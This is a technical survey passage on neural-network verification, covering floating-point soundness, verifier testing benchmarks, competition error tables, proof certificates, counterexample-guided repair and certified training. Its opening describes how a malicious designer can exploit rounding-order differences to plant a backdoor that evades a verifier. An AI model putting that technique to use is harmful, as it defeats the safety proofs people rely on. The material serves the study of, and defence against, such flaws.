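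A computer that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right in double precision loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2⁵³. If it adds the two 1s first, it returns the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that also adds the 1s first, even with careful rounding, gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. That interval is correct for the verifier's order, but it doesn't contain the output of a machine that adds from left to right.

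The designer of a malicious network can use this difference to detect where the network is running. After subtracting 2⁵³, the result is 2 on one machine and 0 on the other, and later layers can use it to swap two classes. The network then behaves as proved in most environments but not in one. A verifier that considers only exact arithmetic cannot detect this, even if its code has no bugs.

Jia and Rinard considered several remedies. The simplest is to add a safety margin, such as verifying changes up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. This makes accidental errors less likely but guarantees nothing, because an attacker can scale the network so that the errors exceed any fixed margin. Exact arithmetic would be slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which common deep-learning libraries don't support. Bounding the rounding error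 is more practical, but each proof then holds only for particular implementations, so changing the hardware or convolution algorithm can invalidate it.

The cleanest way to eliminate rounding error is to restrict all the network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the computer can remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. However, such *quantised* networks are less well studied than ordinary ones, both for robust training and for verification.

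Some tools do account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. They made the claim without restriction in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), where the tool ran without a GPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU, and they limited the claim to CPUs. In slides, the car-parts company Continental (2026) announced two verifiers that allow for different orders of operations and can bound the effect of such backdoors. The work was still awaiting publication, so outsiders could not yet assess it.

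### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Most bugs in verifiers are probably ordinary programming mistakes, not the rounding errors that attacks exploit. They are hard to notice because nobody knows the correct answer to most difficult verification tasks. If every tool reports "unsat" and nobody finds a counterexample, the answer may be right, or the tools may share a mistake.

The SAT ReLU benchmark can expose wrong answers because it starts from logic puzzles whose answers are already known. Edoardo Manino created it by generating 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables and turning each into a network, using a construction similar to the NP-completeness proof. One output reaches 1 only if all the clauses are true. The other becomes positive if any input is a fraction, which rules out solutions where a variable is neither true nor false. A verifier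 that reports "unsat" for a network built from a solvable puzzle must contain an error.

Puzzle networks look nothing like trained classifiers, so testing with them may miss bugs that occur only in realistic architectures. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hides counterexamples inside trained networks. Each network is trained to give wrong answers at a few chosen inputs and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Ordinary attacks fail to find the planted inputs, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. Any proof it produces is wrong, because a counterexample exists. The benchmark contains 26 networks of different types, including image transformers, with 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

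A verifier can also test itself while it runs. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. For example, if the verifier had bounded y by [0, 1.8], the input (1, 0) would reveal the error because it produces a y outside that range.

All these are tests, so passing them doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

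### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The yearly competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one, so a single mistake cancels 15 successes. When tools disagree, the one that reports "sat" has to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list the incorrect results in the main part of the 2026 competition, together with "sat" answers that lacked a counterexample:

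| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools have no entry. One of them is Vibecheck, whose developers had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months.

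The table counts two kinds of fault together. A false "unsat" means the verifier is unsound, while a "sat" with a bad counterexample may come from a mistake in how the tool writes its output file. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since all 254 of Agate's correct answers were "unsat". The published totals don't separate the two kinds of error for the other tools.

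A low error count is also weak evidence of soundness, because a false "unsat" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers only on sampling, yet the organisers accepted 204 of them, and the table lists only two errors for the tool. They plan to explore judging results against known answers in future competitions, which would make benchmarks such as SAT ReLU more effective.

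### When is a counterexample valid?

Even a "sat" answer can be disputed if the violation is tiny. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. For example, the claim that y ≤ 2.00005 on the square is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input (1.00005, 0), which lies just outside the square and gives y = 2.0001. The organisers could then accept both this counterexample and another tool's proof that none exists.

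The 2026 rules require the input to meet the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the output with the specification:

- If the output breaks the postcondition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that reported "unsat" lose points.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool gets full points, but tools that reported "unsat" lose nothing.

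In the example, the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which is within 0.0001 of a violation. A tool that submits this input gets full points for a wrong answer, and a tool that proves the claim also gets full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It protects correct proofs without penalizing tools for small rounding differences. But the reference program also rounds, so a different version of it could still change the verdict in borderline cases.

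### Checking the verifier's rules

Another approach is to prove that the verifier itself is sound. Developers usually prove their abstract transformers sound on paper and then write thousands of lines of code, which may not match the proof. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for describing verifiers. A developer states which constraints the verifier keeps for each neuron and how each operation changes them. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands in the existing C implementation.

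The system turns each rule into a logical formula and gives it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, Z3 has to confirm that the line never falls below the ReLU between the limits l and u. In the running network, this line is a/2 + 1. If a programmer mistakenly wrote a/2 − 1, Z3 could refute the rule with a = 2, where the ReLU gives 2 and the line gives 0.

Substitution back through the layers is harder to check because the number of layers isn't known in advance. The developer has to supply a statement that should remain true throughout. The system then checks that the statement holds at the start and that each substitution preserves it, as in a correctness proof for an ordinary program loop. According to Singh and colleagues, the checks take a few minutes and cover networks of any architecture up to a bounded size. But the rules describe exact real numbers,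 so a verified description can still produce wrong results when a computer rounds its calculations.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier doesn't have to be trustworthy if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. A layer-by-layer certificate is such a proof, but a complete verifier usually has to record its tree of splits as well.

The root of the tree contains all the constraints on a possible counterexample: the precondition, the network's equations, and the negation of the postcondition. Each branch ends in a *leaf*, where the constraints have no common solution.

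If every ReLU in a leaf is fixed as on or off, the leaf's constraints are all linear. When linear constraints have no solution, *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that there are multipliers, non-negative for the inequalities, that expose a contradiction. Adding the multiplied constraints cancels every variable and leaves a false statement such as 0 < 0. The verifier stores these multipliers in the leaf.

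To prove y ≤ 2 for the running network, the verifier assumes y > 2 and splits on both hidden neurons. In the leaf where both are on, y = 2x₁. The proof uses the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 with multiplier 2, and adds

2x₁ ≤ 2, y − 2x₁ = 0, −y < −2.

The left sides add up to 0 and so do the right sides, which gives 0 < 0. In the leaf where only the first neuron is on, y = x₁ + x₂. Here the proof uses x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1:

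x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, y − x₁ − x₂ = 0, −y < −2.

The sum is again 0 < 0. The case with only the second neuron on is the same, but with −x₂ ≤ 1 in place of x₂ ≤ 1. If both neurons are off, y = 0, which contradicts y > 2.

A leaf can also contain unstable neurons, as in the shorter, three-part proof of y ≤ 2. Its upper line for h₂ is valid only if a₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the proof must justify these limits too. It can do so with the same kind of sum, since a₂ = x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 + 1.

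The checker has three tasks:

- confirm that the root describes the right network and property
- confirm that each split covers both signs of the neuron's input
- multiply and add the constraints in each leaf, and confirm that the result is false

The checker doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. A mistake there can make the checker reject the proof of a true property, but not accept a false one. For instance, if rounding turned the multiplier 2 into 2.0000001, the x₁ terms would no longer cancel and the checker would reject the leaf. The checker can use exact fractions because adding up constraints takes much less work than searching for a proof.

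Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method for generating and checking proofs. The proof checker may also contain bugs, but it is small enough to verify, and researchers have verified one checker with Imandra, a theorem prover. Even then, the proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for the deployed network, which rounds its calculations.

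### The size of the proofs

The main practical problem is the size of the proof. A tree with s splits has s + 1 leaves, and each leaf needs its own multipliers. A proof with as many splits as Reluplex needed for property 6 of the collision-avoidance system would have more than half a million leaves. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) add in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that storing the proof takes a lot of memory, and that the verifier has to turn off optimisations for which it cannot produce proofs. Producing a proof can therefore also slow verification.

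One proposal is to write the proof for a smaller network. The full proof then has two parts. The first shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and an existing proof-producing verifier such as Marabou can produce this part. The second shows that the smaller network covers every behavior of the original.

To shrink the network, they use a method from the tool CORA, which removes neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer to cover what those neurons could have contributed. In the running network, removing h₂ gives

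y = h₁ + e, where e can be any number in [0, 2].

The proof of coverage only has to show that h₂ lies in [0, 2], which takes one step of interval arithmetic. The smaller network then has a single ReLU, and its output is at most 4. This proves y ≤ 4 but not y ≤ 3, so the method would have to restore the neuron to prove the tighter bound.

To avoid wasted work, the procedure first runs an ordinary verifier on the smaller network and produces a proof only if the result is "unsat". If a counterexample is spurious, the procedure refines the network, as in CEGAR. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be much smaller, but they describe the work as preliminary and have not yet measured the savings.

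Competitors still don't have to supply proofs for their "unsat" answers. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal of the competition.

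## Does retraining on counterexamples repair a network?

A "sat" answer gives the user a counterexample, but the network is still faulty. *Repair* means changing a trained network so that a violated property holds. The most common method is to retrain the network on its counterexamples in a loop:

1. Run the verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, collect one or more counterexamples.
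3. Choose an acceptable output for each and add the pairs to the training data, or add a penalty to the training loss for each counterexample that the network still gets wrong.
4. Retrain the network and go back to step 1.

A repair should also preserve the network's correct behaviour. Researchers call any loss of that behaviour *drawdown* and usually measure it as the drop in test accuracy.

### A robot arm in 2010

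Pulina and Tacchella built an early version of this loop in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their network takes the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500, and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. They gave it three hidden neurons and trained it on 141 simulated positions, all between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The property requires every prediction to stay in that range. The network's typical error was 0.024 metres, which is good by the usual standards.

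The network's hidden neurons use the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, instead of a ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella divide the input axis into steps of width p and cover the curve over each step with a box. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over a step. The abstraction therefore allows any value from σ at the step's left end to p/4 above it. With p = 0.5, for example, it allows values from 0.5 to 0.625 for a pre-activation between 0 and 0.5, where the true maximum is about 0.622.

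Smaller steps give tighter bounds but make the solver much slower. One check took 0.13 seconds with a step size of p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and 27 hours with p = 0.005. The tool, NeVer, therefore starts with wide steps and divides p by 1.1 after each spurious counterexample. For the unrepaired network, it proved that predictions stay within ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than the target, and found a real violation of the ±0.55 bound.

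Pulina and Tacchella then retrained the network on the *spurious* counterexamples. They reasoned that the real network may also predict poorly on inputs where the abstraction breaks the limit. On the first such input, the network predicted 0.484 metres, inside the ±0.575 range under test, but the simulator gave 0.17. After they added this input with the simulator's answer and retrained, NeVer could prove ±0.4. Adding a second input brought the range down to ±0.355, almost the target.

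To test whether any extra data would have worked as well, they also trained ten networks per round with a random input added instead. The provable ranges for these networks were ±0.47 to ±0.6 in the first round and ±0.4 to ±0.56 in the second. This is good evidence that the choice of input matters, though it comes from only two rounds on one small network.

Most users have no simulator that gives the right answer for any input. The automated version of the loop therefore labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. This version reached ±0.45. In the example above, the label would have been 0.484, not 0.17. Pulina and Tacchella warn that retraining on a single extra example sometimes lost a bound that NeVer had already proved.

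### Fixing points is not fixing the property

The running network shows why a retrained network needs a new proof. Suppose that training can change its two output weights, so that y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and take the false claim y ≤ 1.5. The loop could run like this:

| Round | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | counterexample (1, 0), where y = 2 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | counterexample (1, −1), where y = 2 |
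| 3 | (0.5, 0.75) | proved: the largest y is 1.5 |

After the first retraining, the input (1, 0) gives exactly 1.5, so it is no longer a counterexample. But lowering w₁ has no effect at (1, −1), because the first hidden neuron is off there. For non-negative weights, the largest output on the square is the larger of 2w₁ and 2w₂, so the property holds only if both weights are at most 0.75.

Retraining can also create new violations. The weights (0.25, 1.25) fix (1, 0) just as well, but they raise the output at (0.7, −0.7) from an acceptable 1.4 to 1.75. The guarantee comes from the final verification, which covers the whole square, whereas rerunning the network on the corrected points tests only those points.

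The final weights also cause some drawdown. At (0.5, 0.5), the original network output 1, well below the limit, but the repaired network outputs 0.5. The weights (0.75, 0.75) would have satisfied the property with a smaller change.

### SpecRepair: penalties instead of new labels

To add a counterexample to the training data, someone has to choose a correct output for it. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, avoid this choice with a penalty. They turn the property into a function s(x) that is negative exactly when x is a counterexample. For y ≤ 1.5 this is s(x) = 1.5 − y, which is −0.5 at (1, 0). Retraining then minimises

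ordinary loss + μ₁ max(0, −s(x₁)) + μ₂ max(0, −s(x₂)) + …,

with one term for each counterexample found. Every weight μ starts at 1 and doubles if its counterexample survives a round of training. The ordinary loss stays in the sum to preserve accuracy.

SpecRepair uses the same function to find counterexamples. A general-purpose optimiser searches for inputs where s is as low as possible, and the verifier, ERAN, runs only when this search finds nothing. One run of ERAN is usually enough.

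The tests covered ACAS Xu networks and robustness to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel around single images. The accuracies after repair are medians over the successful repairs.

| Networks | Repaired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 of 36 tasks | 100% by definition | 99.5% |
| MNIST, five hidden layers of 100 neurons | 100 of 100 | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 88 of 100 | 58.6% | 69.6% |

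The ACAS Xu training data is not public, so "accuracy" there means agreement with the original network on random inputs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 11 points, presumably because the original network was not fully trained, so that result is weak evidence about drawdown.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with other tools, checking every result with ERAN, and found that no tool was best on every task. nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, repaired 29 of the ACAS Xu tasks and was much faster, but agreement with the original network fell to 87.6%. On MNIST it repaired 84 cases, and its 97.3% accuracy was slightly higher than SpecRepair's. DL2, which adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't verify the result, repaired only 3 of the ACAS Xu tasks and 10 of the MNIST cases, but it repaired all 100 CIFAR-10 cases, with an accuracy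 of 61.8%.

The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks. All 28 successes concern property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. SpecRepair failed on the other three tasks. For property 7 on one network, the verifier returned "unknown". On a second network, SpecRepair ran out of time both on property 8 and on five properties at once. nRepair also failed on all three tasks.

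### Must the loop end?

Nothing so far rules out that the verifier finds a new counterexample after every retraining, forever. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when this can happen. They describe repair as an optimisation problem: choose the weights θ that

minimise J(θ), subject to: for every x that meets the precondition, f(x) meets the postcondition.

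J measures what the repair should preserve, such as the training loss or closeness to the old weights. There is one constraint for each input, so there are infinitely many. The loop uses only a finite number of them, those for the counterexamples found so far, and adds more in each round.

If the loop stops and each round has found the best weights for its list, the result is the best possible repair as measured by J. The last round had fewer constraints than the full problem, so no full repair can score better, and the verifier has shown that these weights satisfy every constraint. In the running network, the smallest change that corrects (1, 0) moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75). These weights satisfy the whole property, so the loop would stop after one retraining. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that each round finds the best weights.

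The loop provably ends for linear models if the precondition is a box (or another bounded shape with flat sides) and the verifier always returns the counterexample with the largest violation. In a linear model, the largest violation is at a corner of the box. A box has finitely many corners, and the verifier can't return the same corner twice, so it eventually runs out of counterexamples. The same argument works for a single ReLU or logistic neuron. The number of rounds may still be impractical, since a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

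With an unbounded set of inputs, the loop can run forever. A simplified version of the paper's example has one weight θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The weight θ = −1 works, but retraining minimizes J, which here is the first output. J is lowest when θ is zero or more, so retraining never produces a negative weight. For any θ ≥ 0, every x ≥ θ is a counterexample. Retraining on a counterexample x raises θ to at least x + 1, the next counterexample is larger, and θ and x both grow without limit.

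Most real properties have bounded inputs, which rules out this kind of escape. But the worst input of a deep network can be anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change, so the argument about corners doesn't apply either. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove termination for deep networks with bounded inputs, the most important case in practice.

### The worst counterexample or any counterexample?

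Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, so the loop of verification and retraining may never end, even for a linear model. For example, the output θ − x is at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1 only if θ is at least 1. If retraining chooses the smallest θ that corrects the known counterexamples, a verifier that returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, leads to θ = 1 in one round. But a verifier that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always below 1/2. Each round would then raise θ only enough to correct the latest counterexample, so θ would never reach 1/2.

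To see whether this happens in practice, Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier, using SpecRepair's retraining step with both. The slides for their talk give the percentages. Times within 30 seconds of each other count as ties, so each pair of percentages can add up to less than 100%.

| Networks | Repairs | Less time: any / worst | Fewer rounds: any / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
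| ACAS Xu | 34 | 97% / 0% | 18% / 79% |
| MNIST | 50 | 86% / 6% | 20% / 56% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 10% / 9% | 28% / 56% |
| Database index | 50 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Searching for the worst counterexample usually reduced the number of rounds on the first three sets of networks, but on ACAS Xu and MNIST the extra search time exceeded any time saved. The endless sequence never appeared, so verifiers evidently don't return the worst-case sequences that the proof allows, though the paper leaves open why. In earlier experiments with SpecRepair, more repairs succeeded when the counterexamples were severe. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the SpecRepair experiments measured successes rather than time and, instead of a verifier, used a fast search that can miss counterexamples.

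Such fast searches may combine the two advantages. In the MNIST experiments, projected gradient descent was about ten times faster than the verifier that stops early and sometimes found worse violations. The retraining loop can run this search until it finds no more violations, and only then start the verifier.

For linear models, the argument about corners makes the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues tested this on small regression models that predict where a database stores a record. Each model has one input, so a property needs checking only at the two ends of the input's range, and an optimiser can find the best repair directly. With the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after this repair, compared with 58% after SpecRepair and 30% after Ouroboros, another repair loop. Both loops therefore failed on many models that had a valid repair.

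### Imitating nearby correct behaviour

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu et al., 2023) takes the new labels from the network's own correct answers. Its tool, BIRDNN, samples inputs from the regions where the property fails and separates those that satisfy the postcondition from those that violate it. For each violating sample, it finds the acceptable outputs closest to the bad output and uses their average as the new label. If the average breaks the postcondition, it uses the single closest output instead. In the running example, an input with output 2 would get a label just below 1.5. If a region contains no acceptable samples, the tool widens the region slightly until it contains some.

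BIRDNN then retrains the network on these samples and ordinary data, giving both equal weight. A second version adjusts only a few selected neurons. The tests compared BIRDNN with Veritex on three ACAS Xu networks, including the two on which SpecRepair had failed to repair properties 7 and 8. Veritex, a slower tool, computes the exact set of unsafe outputs and trains the network to move them into the safe region.

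| Network | BIRDNN | Veritex |
|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ | 1.3 s | 5 s |
| N₁,₉ | 175 s | over 3 hours |
| N₂,₉ | 87 s | 36 min |

After repair, BIRDNN's networks were correct on all 5,000 test samples, including inputs that had previously violated the property and inputs that had not. But BIRDNN omits the final verification, so none of these networks has been proved to satisfy the property. Even if the samples were uniformly random, passing all 5,000 would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.06%. Liang and colleagues call a repair provable if the retraining loss falls to zero, but zero loss guarantees correct behavior only on the samples. They describe their guarantee as probabilistic and name a provable version as future work.

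### Training a new network in every round

In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) still require a proof for the final network, but after each failure they train a new one from random weights and carry over only the growing data set. Computer scientists first used this method, called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, to generate programs.

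Their verifier, built on the optimiser Gurobi, returns up to 50 counterexamples per round. For each one, the tool solves a small optimisation problem to find the output closest to the network's that satisfies the property. If the property is y ≤ 1.5, the corrected output for the counterexample (1, 0) would be 1.5. To get more data without solving more optimisation problems, the tool adds random noise to each corrected example 20 times and keeps the results that still satisfy the property.

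The test case was a household robot. From 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the nearest person, a network scores how appropriate eight actions would be. The data set contains 11,050 scenes that people had rated. Zavatteri and colleagues wrote two rules:

- If a child is within 0.6 metres, mopping the floor must be the least appropriate action.
- Mopping with a person within 0.6 metres must never score higher than mopping in any scene with an animal within 0.6 metres.

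The second rule compares two scenes, so the verifier needs two copies of the network, as it does for individual fairness. The researchers tried five network shapes, each with 54 to 100 hidden neurons, at three learning rates, for a total of 15 runs per rule.

| | Child rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a proof | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Rounds | 16 to 65 | 2 to 136 |
| Total time | 14 min to 2 h 28 min | 43 s to 14 h 16 min |
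| Test loss of the first network | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0.059 to 0.063 |
| Test loss of the proved network | 0.061 to 0.067 | 0.066 to 0.161 |

The child rule had little effect on the loss. For the animal rule, the three runs that took 62 rounds or more also had the highest final losses, between 0.105 and 0.161. The longest run added 118,480 examples to an original training set of 8,840. The artificial data may have outweighed the human ratings, though the paper doesn't test this.

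Obeying the rules also requires some increase in loss. About 2% of the scenes have a child within 0.6 metres, and in three quarters of those the human ratings break the child rule. A network that obeys the rule has to disagree with these ratings, including the ones in the test set.

Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability because a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property and, by learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. This argument doesn't yet settle the question that Boetius and colleagues left open. The theory assumes random examples and allows a small error rate, but the loop trains on counterexamples that a verifier searches for, and it ends only when no errors remain. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a fuller analysis to future work.

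### New violations, forgetting and cost

In all these loops, retraining could move the fault elsewhere. Keeping every old counterexample in the training problem helps stop a fault from returning at the same input, and adding noisy copies extends the correction to nearby inputs. The final verification then rules out any remaining violation of the same property, but the retrained network may break other properties unless the loop includes them too. SpecRepair can include them, but its one attempt to enforce five ACAS Xu properties together hit the three-hour limit.

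Retraining can also reduce a network's accuracy on its original task. To limit this, SpecRepair keeps the original loss in its objective, and the Padua loop uses the smallest correction that satisfies the property. Still, each of the 100 MNIST cases secured the neighbourhood of only one image, and the median drop in accuracy was 1.8 percentage points, or about 180 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. When SpecRepair repaired ten images at once, the median accuracy fell further, to 93.1%. With 25 at once it was 93.5%, but only three of the four attempts succeeded. Repairing a classifier image by image is therefore not a practical way to make it robust in general.

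The third problem is that retraining requires repeated verification, and a single proof can take exponential time. Most proposed solutions reduce the number of verifier runs by searching for counterexamples with faster methods first or by collecting many of them in each run. In 29 of the 30 runs in the Padua experiments, training took far longer than verification, which used at most 5% of the total time. In the remaining run, with 100 hidden neurons, verification took 5,772 of 8,863 seconds. Verification could also take most of the time for larger networks.

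The loop also has no next step when the verifier returns "unknown". The repaired network from the running example, with weights (0.5, 0.75), never exceeds 1.5, but linear bounds without splitting only show that y ≤ 2. A verifier that relies on these bounds can't prove the property, and there is no counterexample to train on. One remedy is to train on the bounds, so that the network becomes easier to prove correct.

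## Can a network be trained so that the proof succeeds?

Researchers who want a network that they can prove correct can train it on the verifier's own bounds, a method called *certified training*.

Ordinary training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on a training example. For robustness, what matters is the largest loss anywhere in the example's neighbourhood. Finding it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so researchers approximate it from below or from above:

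- *Adversarial training* runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and minimises the loss at the worst input the attack finds. There may be a worse one, so this loss is a lower bound on the largest loss.
- Certified training computes bounds on the outputs with a fast, incomplete verifier and minimises the largest loss that those bounds allow. This is an upper bound.

For a classifier, the *margin* over a wrong class is the correct class's score minus the wrong one's. The verifier computes a lower limit mᵢ on each margin, valid for the whole neighbourhood, and the certified version of the usual loss is

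log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Suppose there is only one wrong class. The margin is 3 at the original image and 1 at the worst input PGD finds, but the bounds guarantee only that it never falls below −1. The ordinary loss is then 0.05, the adversarial loss 0.31 and the certified loss 1.31, and the true worst-case loss lies somewhere between 0.31 and 1.31. Reducing the adversarial loss proves nothing about the inputs the attack missed. But if training brings the certified loss below log 2, about 0.69, the lower bound on the margin is positive, which proves that the network is robust around this image.

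Gradient descent works on this loss because the bounds come from simple arithmetic on the weights, so a computer can differentiate them just as it differentiates the network's output.

### The price on the running network

Suppose the two output weights of the network in the running example are equal, so that y = w(h₁ + h₂), and the property is y ≤ 1.5. How large can w be?

| Method | Upper limit on y | Largest w it can prove | Output at (0.5, 0.5) |
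|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 2w | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds | 3w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervals | 4w | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The original network, with w = 1, outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5). Certified training with intervals would minimise a penalty such as max(0, 4w − 1.5), which pushes w down to 0.375. Adversarial training that finds the worst input would minimise max(0, 2w − 1.5) and stop at w = 0.75, where the property is true but neither kind of bound can prove it without splitting. Training with intervals would thus lower w by 0.625, two and a half times the 0.25 that the property requires.

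Training can also tighten the bounds by changing the hidden weights. Let the hidden neurons be ReLU(x₁ + cx₂) and ReLU(x₁ − cx₂), where c is 1 in the original network. For any c between 0 and 1, the true maximum is still 2w, but the interval limit is 2w(1 + c). At c = 0 the intervals are exact and w can rise to 0.75 again, but the network ignores x₂. With w = 1, the original network outputs 1 at (0, 1), while the network with c = 0 outputs 0.

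### ART: dividing the input set during training

Another way to tighten the bounds is to cut the input set into smaller regions. If we cut the square into equal strips along x₂, the interval limits improve quickly:

| Strips | Interval limit on y | Largest provable w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4w | 0.375 |
| 2 | 3w | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5w | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.25w | 0.667 |

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) alternates such cuts with training. For each region, the tool bounds the outputs and measures how far the worst output within the bounds is from satisfying the postcondition. The sum of these distances is the *correctness loss*. If it is zero, the bounds prove that every region satisfies the property. Otherwise the tool adjusts the weights to reduce the correctness loss and the ordinary loss together, and bisects the regions with the largest distances. It uses the gradient of the loss and the region's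 width to choose the input dimension where a cut seems likely to help most. On a toy network with two inputs, the correctness loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 regions.

Lin and colleagues tested ART on the collision-avoidance networks, using DeepPoly to compute the bounds. They sampled 10,000 inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled them with the original networks' outputs, so "accuracy" again means agreement with the original network.

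| Networks | Cuts during training | Proved safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that violated a property | yes | 100% | 96.1% |
| 36 that violated a property | no | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 9 that were already safe | yes | 100% | 96.3% |
| 9 that were already safe | no | 88.9% | 94.3% |

The cuts improved both safety and accuracy, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. Some disagreement with the 36 faulty networks is unavoidable, since their answers break the properties. Unnecessary changes are easier to see in the nine networks that were already safe, where ART still altered almost 4% of the answers. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) later compared methods and also found that ART made all 45 networks safe, but measured an accuracy loss of nearly six percentage points.

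Lin and colleagues also tried retraining eight of the networks on counterexamples or on sampled inputs, and in most cases neither method enforced the properties. They stopped the counterexample runs after 20 passes through the data, when they saw no further improvement.

The correctness loss is not guaranteed to reach zero. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, ART had to enforce 500 robustness properties. After 100 passes it had proved 481, up from 328 for the original network, but accuracy had fallen from 99.9% to 96.8%. Without cuts, it proved 420 and accuracy fell to 86.3%.

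### Interval bound propagation as a training method

Cutting the input set into regions works for networks with five or six inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so cutting once in every dimension would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions. Image classifiers therefore need bounds that are fast enough to compute for the whole neighbourhood of every training image.

Intervals require the least computation, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bound propagation (IBP) is at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training.

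Starting directly with the full neighbourhood makes training unstable, because the intervals of an untrained network are very wide. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018 at about the same time as Mirman and colleagues, instead increased the radius gradually from zero to ε over hundreds of passes through the data. They minimised

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss,

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 during the same period. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this phase by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing from layer to layer, and by adding a penalty that controls how many neurons are on or off.

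The certified loss covers only the training images. After training, researchers run a verifier on each test image and report the *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. This verifier is usually complete and much more precise than the intervals used in training.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with linear bounds often produces worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites two explanations, both about how the loss changes as the weights change. Lee and colleagues (2021) attribute the worse results to a lack of smoothness, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022) to sudden jumps and excessive sensitivity.

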